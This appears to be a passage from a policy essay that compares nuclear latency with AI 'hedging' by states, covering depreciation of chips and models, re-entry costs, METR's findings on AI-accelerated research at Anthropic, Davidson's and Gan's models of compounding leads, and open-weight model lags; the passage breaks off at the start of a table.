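*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck 1990) works through a factory example that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later made standard in their 1994 book. The factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal chances. Interest is 10%. If the firm builds now, its expected sales are worth $1,100, so its expected profit is $300. If it waits a year and builds only if the price rises, it has an even chance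 of a profit worth $850 at that point, and that chance is worth $386 today. Waiting is better by $86, even though building now would be profitable.

The $86 is the value of knowing the price before committing, about $113.6, minus the cost of postponing the factory by a year, about $27.3. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, uses this distinction between gross and net value to separate two measures that Fisher had treated as equivalent. Arrow and Fisher's measure is the value of learning, and Dixit and Pindyck's is what remains after subtracting the cost of delay. The net value is the one that matters for a state considering abstaining.

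Pindyck's firm would do better to build at once if the factory cost less than $642, because it would lose more in sales by waiting than it could gain from what it learned. Pindyck also mentions firms that can't wait, such as one that expects a rival to enter a market with room for only one producer.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bomb would be worth 100 units to a government if its protector abandoned it, but that the government would lose 20 units through sanctions and lost friends if it built one and the protector stayed. The chance of abandonment is 10%. Building now has an expected value of −8, and renouncing the bomb has a value of 0. Keeping the capacity and building only after abandonment is worth 10, so the government should be willing to give up as much as 10 units to keep it. Now suppose that building gets harder while the government waits. If the added difficulty takes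 70 units off the bomb's value by the time the protector leaves, the option is worth only 3. If it takes off 100, the option is worth nothing, because the government learns just as much as before but no longer gains from building.

Arrow and Fisher's planner keeps the choice open by doing nothing. If the pessimists are right about AI, a government keeps its choice open by taking part, because it can usually stop later but can't get back in if it stays out. The option argument would then favour starting early. But money spent on data centres is also hard to recover, so a government has to weigh that loss against the loss of being shut out, and the balance depends on how fast the price of re-entry rises.

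### The 1945 bomb and the 2026 model

Fat Man, the bomb that destroyed much of Nagasaki in August 1945, contained about 6 kg of plutonium. A state building its first bomb today needs roughly the same amount. The IAEA's benchmark of 8 kg allows for losses in manufacture, and the US Department of Energy has said that 4 kg can be enough. A crude device of the 1945 kind would still wreck a city centre, no matter what other countries have built since.

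Reaching this threshold has also become cheaper. The plants that enriched most American uranium during the Cold War pumped gas through porous barriers, which took about fifty times as much electricity as modern centrifuges need for the same work. A state that waits can therefore reach the same threshold for less money, though export controls and the risk of attack may make it politically harder.

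An AI hedger who wants the best models does not have this advantage. According to CloudZero, a company that helps firms track their cloud spending, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, two months after Fable 5.1. A government that had obtained and stored a copy of Fable 5 in June would have been two versions behind within five months, even though its copy would have worked as well as ever.

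How much that matters depends on what the government wants the model for. A bank's security team needs to find the holes in its network before criminals do, so its model becomes less useful if the criminals have a better one. The same goes for a software exporter whose competitors have better coding agents. Nuclear weapons are also partly competitive, but a state with a small arsenal can deter one with a much larger arsenal, and no one has shown that a somewhat weaker AI can offer similar protection against a stronger one.

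### What a hedger can store

A nuclear hedger can put much of its capacity into assets that stay useful for a long time. An AI hedger would have to maintain a reserve of chips, models, data and people, and most of these lose value much faster than they wear out.

| Asset | Physical life | How well it keeps its value |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Half-life of about 24,000 years | For decades, with some chemical cleaning |
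| Centrifuges | A decade or more of continuous running | For as long as they run |
| AI chips | Several years of heavy use | Five years on, the same money buys about seven times the performance |
| Trained model | Indefinite | Months at the frontier, years for a fixed task |
| Training data | Indefinite | Well for old books, badly for anything about current software |
| Skilled staff | A working life | Perhaps a few years without practice |

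Stored plutonium needs some maintenance. Plutonium from power reactors, like most of Japan's, includes an isotope with a half-life of 14 years that decays into americium. Americium emits gamma rays, so workers would have to clean an old stock chemically or shield themselves from it. This is a nuisance for a country with a plutonium industry, but it doesn't change how much plutonium a bomb needs.

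Companies' accounts give one measure of how long chips stay useful. In 2025 Microsoft and Alphabet spread the cost of their servers over six years, and Meta over five and a half. Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. The investor Michael Burry argued late that year that two or three years was more realistic. These are all estimates of how long the machines will earn money, which is usually less time than they take to break.

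Chips stored in a warehouse avoid wear but still become obsolete. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, finds that the performance a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate it would grow by a factor of 7.3 in five years, so a government that stockpiled chips today would lose about 86% of their replacement value by 2031. The loss is far larger relative to the frontier, because the computation in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which would make it about 3,100 times larger in five years. If that growth continued, a cluster that could train a frontier model in three months today would need nearly 800 years to train one in 2031.

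A trained model is easier to preserve because it is a file. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn quotes Jeetu Patel, president of the network equipment maker Cisco, as saying that a frontier model costs $3 billion to $5 billion to train and becomes obsolete within a few months. This is an executive's estimate, and it describes how long customers prefer a model, not how long the model works. Running an old model also gets cheaper. Epoch AI has found that the cost of running models at a fixed level of performance fell by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. But a stored model has no information about events, software or security flaws that came after its training, so its owner would have to keep supplying it.

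Skilled people may be the hardest asset to keep in reserve. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, estimated that research staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing several leading models. Staff forget, retire and move abroad, as weapons designers did. But unlike weapons designers, AI researchers can stay in practice at a company or university, because their skills have an enormous civilian market. A government that changes its mind can also hire foreigners without breaking any treaty, though it would have to outbid the leading developers, and experience of the largest training runs exists mostly inside those companies.

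### Coming back after five years

If a state trained no models from December 2026 to December 2031 and then decided to return, the cost would depend on three assumptions.

The first concerns today's price, which the example sets at $500 million for one frontier training run. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, cost $490 million to train, based on an estimated 246 million chip-hours at a rental price of about $2 each. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data to July 2026 and still puts the costliest known run in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

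The next assumption is the growth rate of that price. Poleg's chart shows about a tenfold rise since GPT-4 in 2023, or roughly a doubling each year. Cottier and colleagues found growth of two to three times a year over the eight years to 2024. Epoch AI's current figure is 3.5 times a year. The slow case below uses 2 and the fast case 3.5.

The last is how fast the price of a given capability falls. Cheaper chips divide it by 1.49 each year. In the example, better algorithms also cut the computation needed to a third each year, an assumption in line with common estimates for language models. Together they divide the price by about 4.5 a year.

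| What the state tries to match in December 2031 | Slow growth | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| The frontier of 2031 | $16 billion | $263 billion |
| The frontier of 2030 | $1.8 billion | $17 billion |
| The frontier of 2026, if its price has not fallen | $500 million | $500 million |
| The frontier of 2026, with cheaper chips | $68 million | $68 million |
| The frontier of 2026, with cheaper chips and better algorithms | $0.3 million | $0.3 million |

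The price of a frontier model rises 32-fold in the slow case (2⁵) and 525-fold in the fast one (3.5⁵), while the price of matching today's best model falls, possibly to $0.3 million. That figure covers only chip time for one successful run, and it assumes that the returning state knows algorithms which the leaders may be keeping secret. The row that counts only cheaper chips is a safer estimate, since a state can buy better chips without knowing anyone's secrets, provided someone will sell them.

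A state could also fix its budget and accept whatever that buys. A model that stood at the frontier L years before December 2031 cost $500 million × g^(5−L) when it was new, where g is the yearly growth in frontier cost, and L years of falling prices have since divided that by 4.47^L. With a constant budget of $500 million, the state would be about 19 months behind the frontier in the slow case and 27 months behind in the fast one. If prices for a given capability never fell, it could match only the 2026 model and would be five years behind. Under these assumptions, a state with a constant budget falls behind by four to six months each year, which is a lot, but much less than the full year that a state with a frozen model loses.

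Whether the state can return to the frontier depends heavily on which growth rate is right. A single training run would cost about 0.5% of France's current annual output in the slow case and about 8% in the fast case. Epoch AI thinks current trends will probably continue through 2030, and its *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, though the growth needs ever more capital. Training runs have room to get bigger. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about twenty times the estimated cost of training Grok 4. The largest known data centre, in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million chips of the type Epoch AI counted for Grok 4, so in theory it could repeat that run in a week.

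Five more years of fast growth would still be a strain. Forlini (2026), reporting on Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing, says the company plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute. A single $263 billion run would take nearly half of that. If investors balked, the frontier would move more slowly, and re-entry would cost less than the fast case implies.

The price of one run also excludes failed experiments and most salaries, and it assumes that the state can rent chips. A state that can't would have to build its own data centre. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, and such a site takes about two years to build. In those two years, the cost of a frontier run would rise another 4-fold in the slow case or 12-fold in the fast one. A state rushing to build a bomb also faces construction delays, but the amount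 of plutonium it needs doesn't change in the meantime.

The leaders have to pay for the 2031 frontier as well. A state that trained a new frontier model every year from 2027 to 2031 would spend $31 billion in total in the slow case and $367 billion in the fast one, while a state that waited and trained only the 2031 model would spend $16 billion or $263 billion. Waiting is cheaper in chip time alone, but the waiting state lacks what the other state gained along the way, such as customers, experienced staff and working data centres. The rising cost of frontier models makes re-entry expensive, but it doesn't make abstention permanent unless being ahead also makes the next model easier to pay for or build, for example because the leaders' AI systems do part of the research.

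### A usable arsenal also has a moving target

The contrast so far is a little overstated, because it compares a country's first bomb with the best AI model. A government that wants to deter a nuclear rival needs weapons that would survive an attack and get through the rival's defences, and both requirements change as the rival's weapons and defences improve.

Britain's experience shows how much this can cost. It tested its first bomb in 1952 and planned to deliver its weapons by bomber, but by the end of the decade Soviet anti-aircraft missiles were making it doubtful that the bombers would reach their targets. Britain was developing a ballistic missile called Blue Streak, but cancelled it in 1960, largely because the missiles would have been easy to destroy on the ground. It then planned to arm its bombers with Skybolt, an American missile, until the United States cancelled that in 1962.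 Polaris missiles on submarines entered service in 1968. By then the Soviet Union was building missile defences around Moscow, so Britain secretly developed a new front end for Polaris, called Chevaline, with decoys to confuse the defenders. Chevaline cost about £1 billion and entered service in 1982.

Britain had American help and a head start over any country that is only latent today. Japan would begin the same race later, after its first device, and against Chinese missiles and sensors. For the kind of nuclear force a threatened state would want, the exercise price (what the state must give up to use the option) does rise over time.

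It rises slowly, however, and may have a limit. Polaris served for fourteen years before it needed Chevaline, while Fable 5 had a successor in about three months. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that even very advanced AI would not give its owner a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defence. The attacker would have to destroy or intercept nearly everything on the first attempt, using a plan never tested in reality, while the defender could use decoys, move weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. If Fearon is right, a modest but survivable arsenal would hold its value even against a country with far better technology.

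His argument covers countries that already have such an arsenal. A state leaving latency would have a handful of warheads in a few places for its first years, and it could not count on hiding them from a rival with excellent AI for analysing satellite images and intercepted messages. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the same volume, adds that leaders act on what they believe. If a government fears that a rival will soon be able to disarm it, it may attack first even if the fear is mistaken. So AI could make the nuclear exit option worse for latent states without much affecting the established powers.

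### Needs that don't depend on rivals

Many government uses of AI have a fixed standard. A tax office needs letters in plain language and forms read correctly, and a rural clinic needs a decent translation of what the patient said. These jobs don't get harder when a foreign company releases a better model, so a follower needs only a good enough one, which gets cheaper every year according to the figures above. For such needs, staying behind looks much more like nuclear latency than the pessimists allow, because the threshold is fixed and the price of meeting it is falling.

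But it's easy to put too many things on that list. The tax office also has to catch fraud, and fraudsters who use better models can forge better documents, so the office's needs depend partly on what fraudsters have, even if nobody there thinks of those needs as competitive. Public expectations can also rise. If patients elsewhere get a diagnosis in minutes from a system that outperforms specialists, voters may not accept a service that was good enough five years earlier, though the government would then lose popularity rather than security.

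Nobody has measured how many of a typical government's needs a fixed level of AI ability would meet and how many depend on what rivals have, and much of the disagreement about AI hedging is about that division. People who think mainly of administration and schooling tend to be comfortable with a follower's position, while those who think of armies and cyberattacks find it alarming. A government could settle part of the matter for itself by asking, for each of its uses of AI, whether the job would get harder if a hostile country's systems doubled in ability.

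Computer security is the clearest case where falling behind the frontier matters. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, so a hospital that relied on it could face attacks it could not anticipate. The same hospital could write its appointment letters in 2031 with a model from 2026 and lose almost nothing.

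## Whether an AI lead compounds

People who say an AI lead "compounds" usually mean that being ahead makes the next advance easier, but they use the word for three situations with quite different consequences for a follower.

### A steady gap, a widening gap and a lengthening lag

Suppose the leader's capability doubles every d months, and the follower's systems match those the leader had L months ago. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

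Gap = 2^(L/d)

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures capability by "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the leader's time horizon is about 3.2 times that of a follower six months behind. The best public models manage tasks of up to 27 hours, so the follower's would manage about 8.5 hours. A year later, the figures would be about 270 and 86 hours. Ordinary growth would have made the difference in hours ten times larger, but the ratio would still be 3.2 and the follower would still be six months behind.

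The gap widens if the lag stays the same while the leader's doubling time falls. With a doubling every month, a six-month lag is a 64-fold (2⁶) gap. The exponent is the number of doublings the leader made during the lag.

The lag itself lengthens only if the follower takes longer to cover the same ground than the leader did:

Monthly growth of the lag = 1 − (follower's speed at a given level ÷ leader's speed when it passed that level)

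If the follower takes a month and a half to make the progress the leader made in a month, the lag grows by a third of a month every month, or four months a year.

| | Lag | Leader's doubling time | Gap now | Gap in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gap | 6 months | 3.6 months | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| Widening gap | 6 months | Falls from 3.6 months to 1 | 3.2 times | 64 times |
| Lengthening lag | Grows from 6 to 14 months | 3.6 months | 3.2 times | 15 times |

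A state that trains no models falls another month behind the leader every month. If it resumes training, it gains on the leader only while it passes through each capability level faster than the leader did. This is often feasible, because matching an old model gets cheaper every year. The state can still catch up this way after the gap has widened, though it may be badly outclassed in the meantime. If even followers that are trying hard fall further behind, a state that has stopped trying has much less hope of catching up.

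Lags are also easier to measure than gaps in capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale on which each extra unit is always the same amount of improvement. A model that handles tasks 64 times longer is not 64 times as capable in any sense that carries over to other measures. Measuring a lag requires only the dates on which two developers reached the same level.

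### AI that does AI research

The usual reason for expecting an AI lead to grow is that AI now does part of the work of improving AI. Better models write more of the code and run more of the experiments for the next model, which then arrives sooner.

By itself, this feedback widens the gap in capability without lengthening the follower's lag. A follower six months behind has models about as good as the leader's were six months ago. If those models help its researchers as much as they helped the leader's, the follower speeds up on the same schedule, six months late. The lag lengthens only if the follower gets less out of equally good models, most likely because it has fewer chips to run them on. Automated research uses a lot of computing power. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents.

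The most detailed evidence that the feedback has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true factor were as low as about 1.3 or as high as about 3.

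Much of the public case rests on Anthropic's adaptation of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but was very unsure.

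When METR included models from all developers, the factor was only 1.4. The difference could mean that Anthropic's lead is growing. But METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could "accelerate other AI developers", so outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case. Anthropic's reason also means that at least one leader is trying to keep followers from learning how it speeds up its research.

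Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. That threshold is roughly a doubling of the fastest pace it had sustained before AI contributed much to the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that models which Anthropic had not released helped to raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who looked only at public models could see one jump in 2026 and otherwise a steady trend. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems improve themselves with little human help.)

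The evidence from public models is more mixed. The doubling time of METR's time horizon has shortened. In January 2026, METR (2026) put it at about six and a half months over the whole record and a little over four months since 2023, and it is now 3.6 months. But models improve fastest at tasks whose answers a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Choosing research directions takes the same kind of judgement, which developers can't easily train because it takes months to find out whether a direction was a good one.

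Udinmwen reports a similar split inside OpenAI. Its agents finished 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal data with extrapolations from METR's charts. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI observed and 41 times longer than Google observed.

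A constant 33-fold error would not affect compounding, because it would change the level of capability but not its growth rate. Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's internal figure also grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, benchmarks exaggerate the feedback as well as the current level, though four months is a short period for judging a trend.

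Counts of code are an even weaker guide to the pace of research. By July 2026 Anthropic's researchers were producing eight times as much code as before, and METR (2026) describes two explanations that could fit this increase. If research needs code and other work, such as choosing and interpreting experiments, in fairly fixed proportions, AI would have had to make coding at least 23 times faster, and researchers would now spend most of their time on the other work. Alternatively, extra code may be very useful in itself, so that a much smaller speed-up in coding led researchers to write far more of it.

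The evidence indicates that well-defined work has sped up at one leading company, probably mostly because of AI. The evidence that this speedup will sustain itself is much weaker.

### What could slow the feedback

Research usually gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Suppose AI does all the research, the amount done each month is proportional to the AI's quality, and every doubling of the total research ever done doubles that quality r times. Better AI does research faster, but each further doubling of quality requires more research. Each doubling of quality then takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before.

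If r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 21% less time than the last, and progress keeps accelerating until something else stops it. If r is 0.75, each doubling takes about 26% longer, and progress slows even though AI does all the work. If r is exactly 1, each doubling takes the same time. A twofold speed-up today isn't enough to tell whether r is above or below 1, because automation can raise the pace once, as people hand over their work, without making each later doubling faster.

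The calculation also leaves out chips. A new training method has to be tested, and the test takes computing power however many AI researchers are available to design it. Some tests also take a fixed amount of time, and extra researchers can't shorten a training run that is already using all the chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, makes a similar point about the company's own staff, who were writing code faster and running more experiments. The company expected overall progress to lag behind these measures because research has so many possible bottlenecks.

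Of the links in the loop that METR's assessment had strengthened, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, was most impressed by how much extra research labour each improvement in AI had produced. The assessment also counts against some economists' view that extra labour achieves almost nothing unless computing power grows faster too, because Anthropic roughly doubled its pace with no acceleration in compute growth. But Davidson thinks compute could still become the constraint later. Some new methods may also work only in larger training runs, so a company with a fixed stock of chips would never discover them. Davidson concludes that accelerating progress "still could go either way". Even without it, full automation would make AI progress two to three times faster.

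Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this.

A compute bottleneck would keep the leaders from pulling away through their AI researchers alone, so the gap with followers would widen less. But it would also slow whoever has fewer chips at every level of capability, so their lag would lengthen. Most states outside the United States and China would be in that position.

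### Davidson's argument about whole economies

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson moves from AI companies to nations and offers two arguments. The main one has three steps:

1. Once AI can do both mental and physical work, a country can turn its output into more labour by building AI systems and robots. The larger its economy, the faster it grows.
2. All countries follow the same growth curve, so at any moment the one with the larger economy is growing faster.
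3. The leading economy's share of world output therefore rises until it produces almost everything.

Davidson models this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the economy's starting size and k sets the strength of the feedback. Take two economies of size 2 and 1, and let k be 0.05 a year. After nine years their sizes are 20 and 1.8. After 9.9 years they are 200 and about 2, so the larger one has 99% of their combined output.

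The smaller economy in this example follows the same curve as the larger one, always exactly ten years behind. The argument therefore describes an extreme widening of the gap between the two economies without any lengthening of the lag. It also depends heavily on its first step, and Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth that much.

Trade weakens the argument. If two countries trade freely, growth depends on the size of their joint economy, so the country that starts out largest can still fall behind. The United States has about 25% of world output, and if everyone else traded with each other, their bloc would outgrow it. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States might pass that threshold, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a comparable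 rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

No country makes everything it needs. If the United States separated its economy from the rest of the world, it would have to rebuild steps of chipmaking that other countries now perform for it. Davidson thinks a determined leading country could manage this, especially if it separated gradually, because losing a few months of growth matters little when an economy is doubling every year.

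The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that rivals can copy the leader. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by publishing a graph of how performance rose with computing power. A company that sells access to a model also gives its customers outputs they can use to train their own.

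A government could try to stop this, but it would have to forbid its own companies from making many profitable sales. Davidson also expects AI to be most valuable in combination with factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. For example, American AI systems might teach workers in German factories to build better robots, which would then be in Germany. So Davidson concludes that one country could outgrow the rest only with a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. The most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian states.

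This matters for the comparison with nuclear latency because, in that scenario, an ally such as Japan could stay inside the growing bloc without a frontier developer of its own, while China or Iran would be shut out. Members might later be excluded too. Davidson notes that a group with 51% of world output could leave the other 49% behind, and that members with 26 of those 51 percentage points could then do the same to the rest of the group. Shared ideology or binding commitments might prevent such a split.

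The other argument is that a country could make its lead last by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled energy in space could have an economy far larger than any on the ground. If each country took a share in proportion to its output, the leader would not become more dominant, but its lead would last. Without those resources, the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and the others would catch up. Davidson's argument about accelerating growth therefore supports a very large lead, but a permanent one only if the leader also seizes something that can't be copied.

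### How fast followers can copy

A common reply to the objection about copying is that leaks and imitation happen at human speed. Engineers change jobs, spies need time to get at files, and rivals take months to work out a method from a few published hints. If AI systems do the research, the leader may no longer be limited to that speed. When capability doubles every month and a follower needs six months to copy anything, its copy is always 64 times weaker than what the leader has by then.

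This is correct about the gap, but a fixed delay in copying produces a fixed lag. The lag lengthens only if followers also take longer and longer to copy. A model by the economist Li Gan helps show when that would happen.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), capability is an index that runs from 0, when AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Computing power doubles every six months, and research becomes ten times as productive between the two points. A leader at full speed takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1, and spends about 15 of them on the first half of the index. The follower starts six months behind, and its monthly progress is

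Follower's progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is copying. Gan sets δ at about 0.106, so copying closes about 10.6% of the gap each month. The follower's own research gets faster as its computing power and capability grow, but it is only 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same date and capability.

With these numbers, copying accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, although it was only six months behind, because copying slows as the gap closes. The follower covers the early part of the distance quickly but has to cover most of the rest with its own weaker research. When the follower's own research has a constant speed a and the gap is G, the catch-up time is ln(1 + δG/a)/δ.

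The follower's own computing power matters a great deal. Without any copying, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would make up the same six months in 4.4 months. Halving the rate of copying in Gan's main case raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5. The leader could also cut the share of its computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to about 0.9% without this follower overtaking it, because copying stops helping once the follower draws level.

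Gan's equation also implies a limit on the lag. A follower with no research of its own is always at a weighted average of the leader's past capability levels, with an average delay of 1/δ, or 9.4 months. As long as the leader doesn't slow down, the lag can't settle above 9.4 months, and it shrinks if the leader accelerates. If the leader's pace doubled every six months, the lag would settle at about 6.4 months, though the capability gap would keep growing.

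This reassuring conclusion for followers assumes that copying closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so a follower copies more when the gap is wider. If people can instead absorb only a fixed amount of new technique each month, the lag grows without limit once the leader moves faster than that. This is the strongest form of the argument about human speed. A fixed rate seems plausible for know-how that passes from engineer to engineer. It seems less plausible where the follower can use its own AI to learn from the leader's outputs or download an open-weight model, since a better model takes no longer to download than a worse one.

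The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, rather than from measurements. Gan derived the 81% from those two figures. In a simpler version of the model, the share due to copying would be 94% with a four-month lag and 58% with an eight-month lag. Gan's follower is also a rival great power with a large AI industry. A middle-sized state that did little research of its own would depend almost wholly on copying and would take far longer to catch up with a leader that stopped.

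### The view that adoption decides

Some scholars doubt that a lead at the frontier matters as much as this implies. In their argument, "diffusion" means the spread of a technology through an economy, whereas Davidson and Gan use it to mean the leaking of know-how to rivals.

Jeffrey Ding finds in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that used general-purpose technologies across many industries. Often they had not invented the technology or dominated the most glamorous new sector. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States spread machine tools and mechanical engineering more widely and became the leading economy. Japan overtook American companies in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s, but the United States adopted computers more thoroughly. Ding attributes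 much of the difference to education, because a country needs many ordinary engineers to adapt a technology to thousands of uses.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between improving AI models, turning models into products, and adopting those products. Adoption can go no faster than people, companies and regulators change their habits. Factory owners got little out of electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and working methods around the motors, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take a similar course, even if the models improve quickly.

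If it takes years to make full use of a better model, a country six or twelve months behind the frontier loses little. Its schools, managers and laws would matter more than its AI developers. A state that stayed out of frontier development could still do well, and its chance of returning later would be less at risk than pessimists suppose.

But the people who feed AI back into AI research don't have to wait for anyone else to adopt it. A few companies employ the researchers, own the chips and can change their working methods in a week. Hacking and some military uses also need only a few skilled users. Slow adoption in hospitals and law firms is therefore compatible with METR's findings at Anthropic, and is weak evidence about whether the lead there compounds. It does limit how much a country's economy gains from the lead. Followers also need access to the technology. Ding's history is mostly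 about technologies that a country could buy or build once it knew how, whereas an AI developer can cut off its customers overnight.

### What evidence could settle the question

These views lead to different predictions, and some of the evidence should come in within a year or two. A developer's lag can be measured from release dates. If followers with serious budgets take longer to get from one level to the next than the leaders did, the lag is lengthening and the pessimists are right about the most important part of their case. If followers keep arriving about as late as before while the leaders speed up, the capability gap is widening but the lag is not lengthening. Followers differ greatly in money and access to chips, so a single average is not enough to judge the record so far.

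The pace of frontier progress would show whether the feedback sustains itself. Epoch AI describes several shapes a capability trend could take, including a straight line, a line with one bend, and curves that keep getting steeper. One bend around late 2025 would suggest a one-off gain, perhaps from new training methods or a first round of automation. A curve that kept steepening while computing power grew at its usual rate would be strong evidence for self-sustaining acceleration. Public models lag behind internal ones, so to track the frontier outsiders would need the kind of access METR had, preferably at several companies.

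Tracking models' progress on judgement would help too. If models start designing evaluations that METR's staff want to use, that would remove one of the main reasons to expect a bottleneck. There is probably less acceleration to come if they still can't do this after another year of rapid gains on checkable tasks.

Ding and Davidson disagree most about national economies. Davidson's main argument implies that growth should diverge in favour of the countries with the best AI and the most output, whereas Ding's view implies that a well-educated country using year-old models should keep pace. Release dates will give an answer sooner than growth figures, because new models appear every few months, while economists would need years of data to tell a lasting divergence in growth from an ordinary boom.

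## How far behind followers have been, and who has caught up

On most measures, followers' lag isn't lengthening, as it would be by now if the leaders' advantage were slowing them down. Recent open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by roughly two to six months on public tests, and by longer on tests that developers can't prepare for. But almost all the developers who have kept up this well are Chinese, so their record is weaker evidence of what France or India could do.

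### How people measure the lag

The usual way to measure the lag is to take the best open-weight model on a given day and find when a closed model first scored as well. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it found that the lag had averaged three months since January 2023, and in May 2026 it found an average of four months since the start of 2026.

The four-month figure depends on a generous rule for deciding when an open model has caught up with an older closed one. Epoch AI resampled its benchmark results many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted the open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. If the rule had required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag would have been six months. The open models also scored eight points lower on the index on average. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen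 by 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points equals about seven months of progress.

The choice of tests makes an even bigger difference. One estimate from about the same time covers 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight whose questions are at least partly private. For each benchmark, it compares when the first closed model and the first open model passed each of a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

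A model trained on public test questions, or on close imitations of them, may score well without being equally good at other work. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a clear case in DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026. The model looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own set of tests (CAISI, 2026). It solved 97% of a public set of maths contest problems, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but scored 44% against 78% on a secret test of rewriting software in another programming language. The maths problems were also too easy to show a large difference between the two models.

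Private tests also have faults, some of which exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose set-ups can contain bugs that lower the scores. OpenAI had access to many of the problems in FrontierMath, a supposedly private benchmark, and this may have helped its models reach each score earlier. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's model on servers it controlled, and still found a lag of eight months.

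Results for a single model can cover most of this range. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the two longest lags in the table. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives another, based on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

| Who measured GLM-5.2 | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
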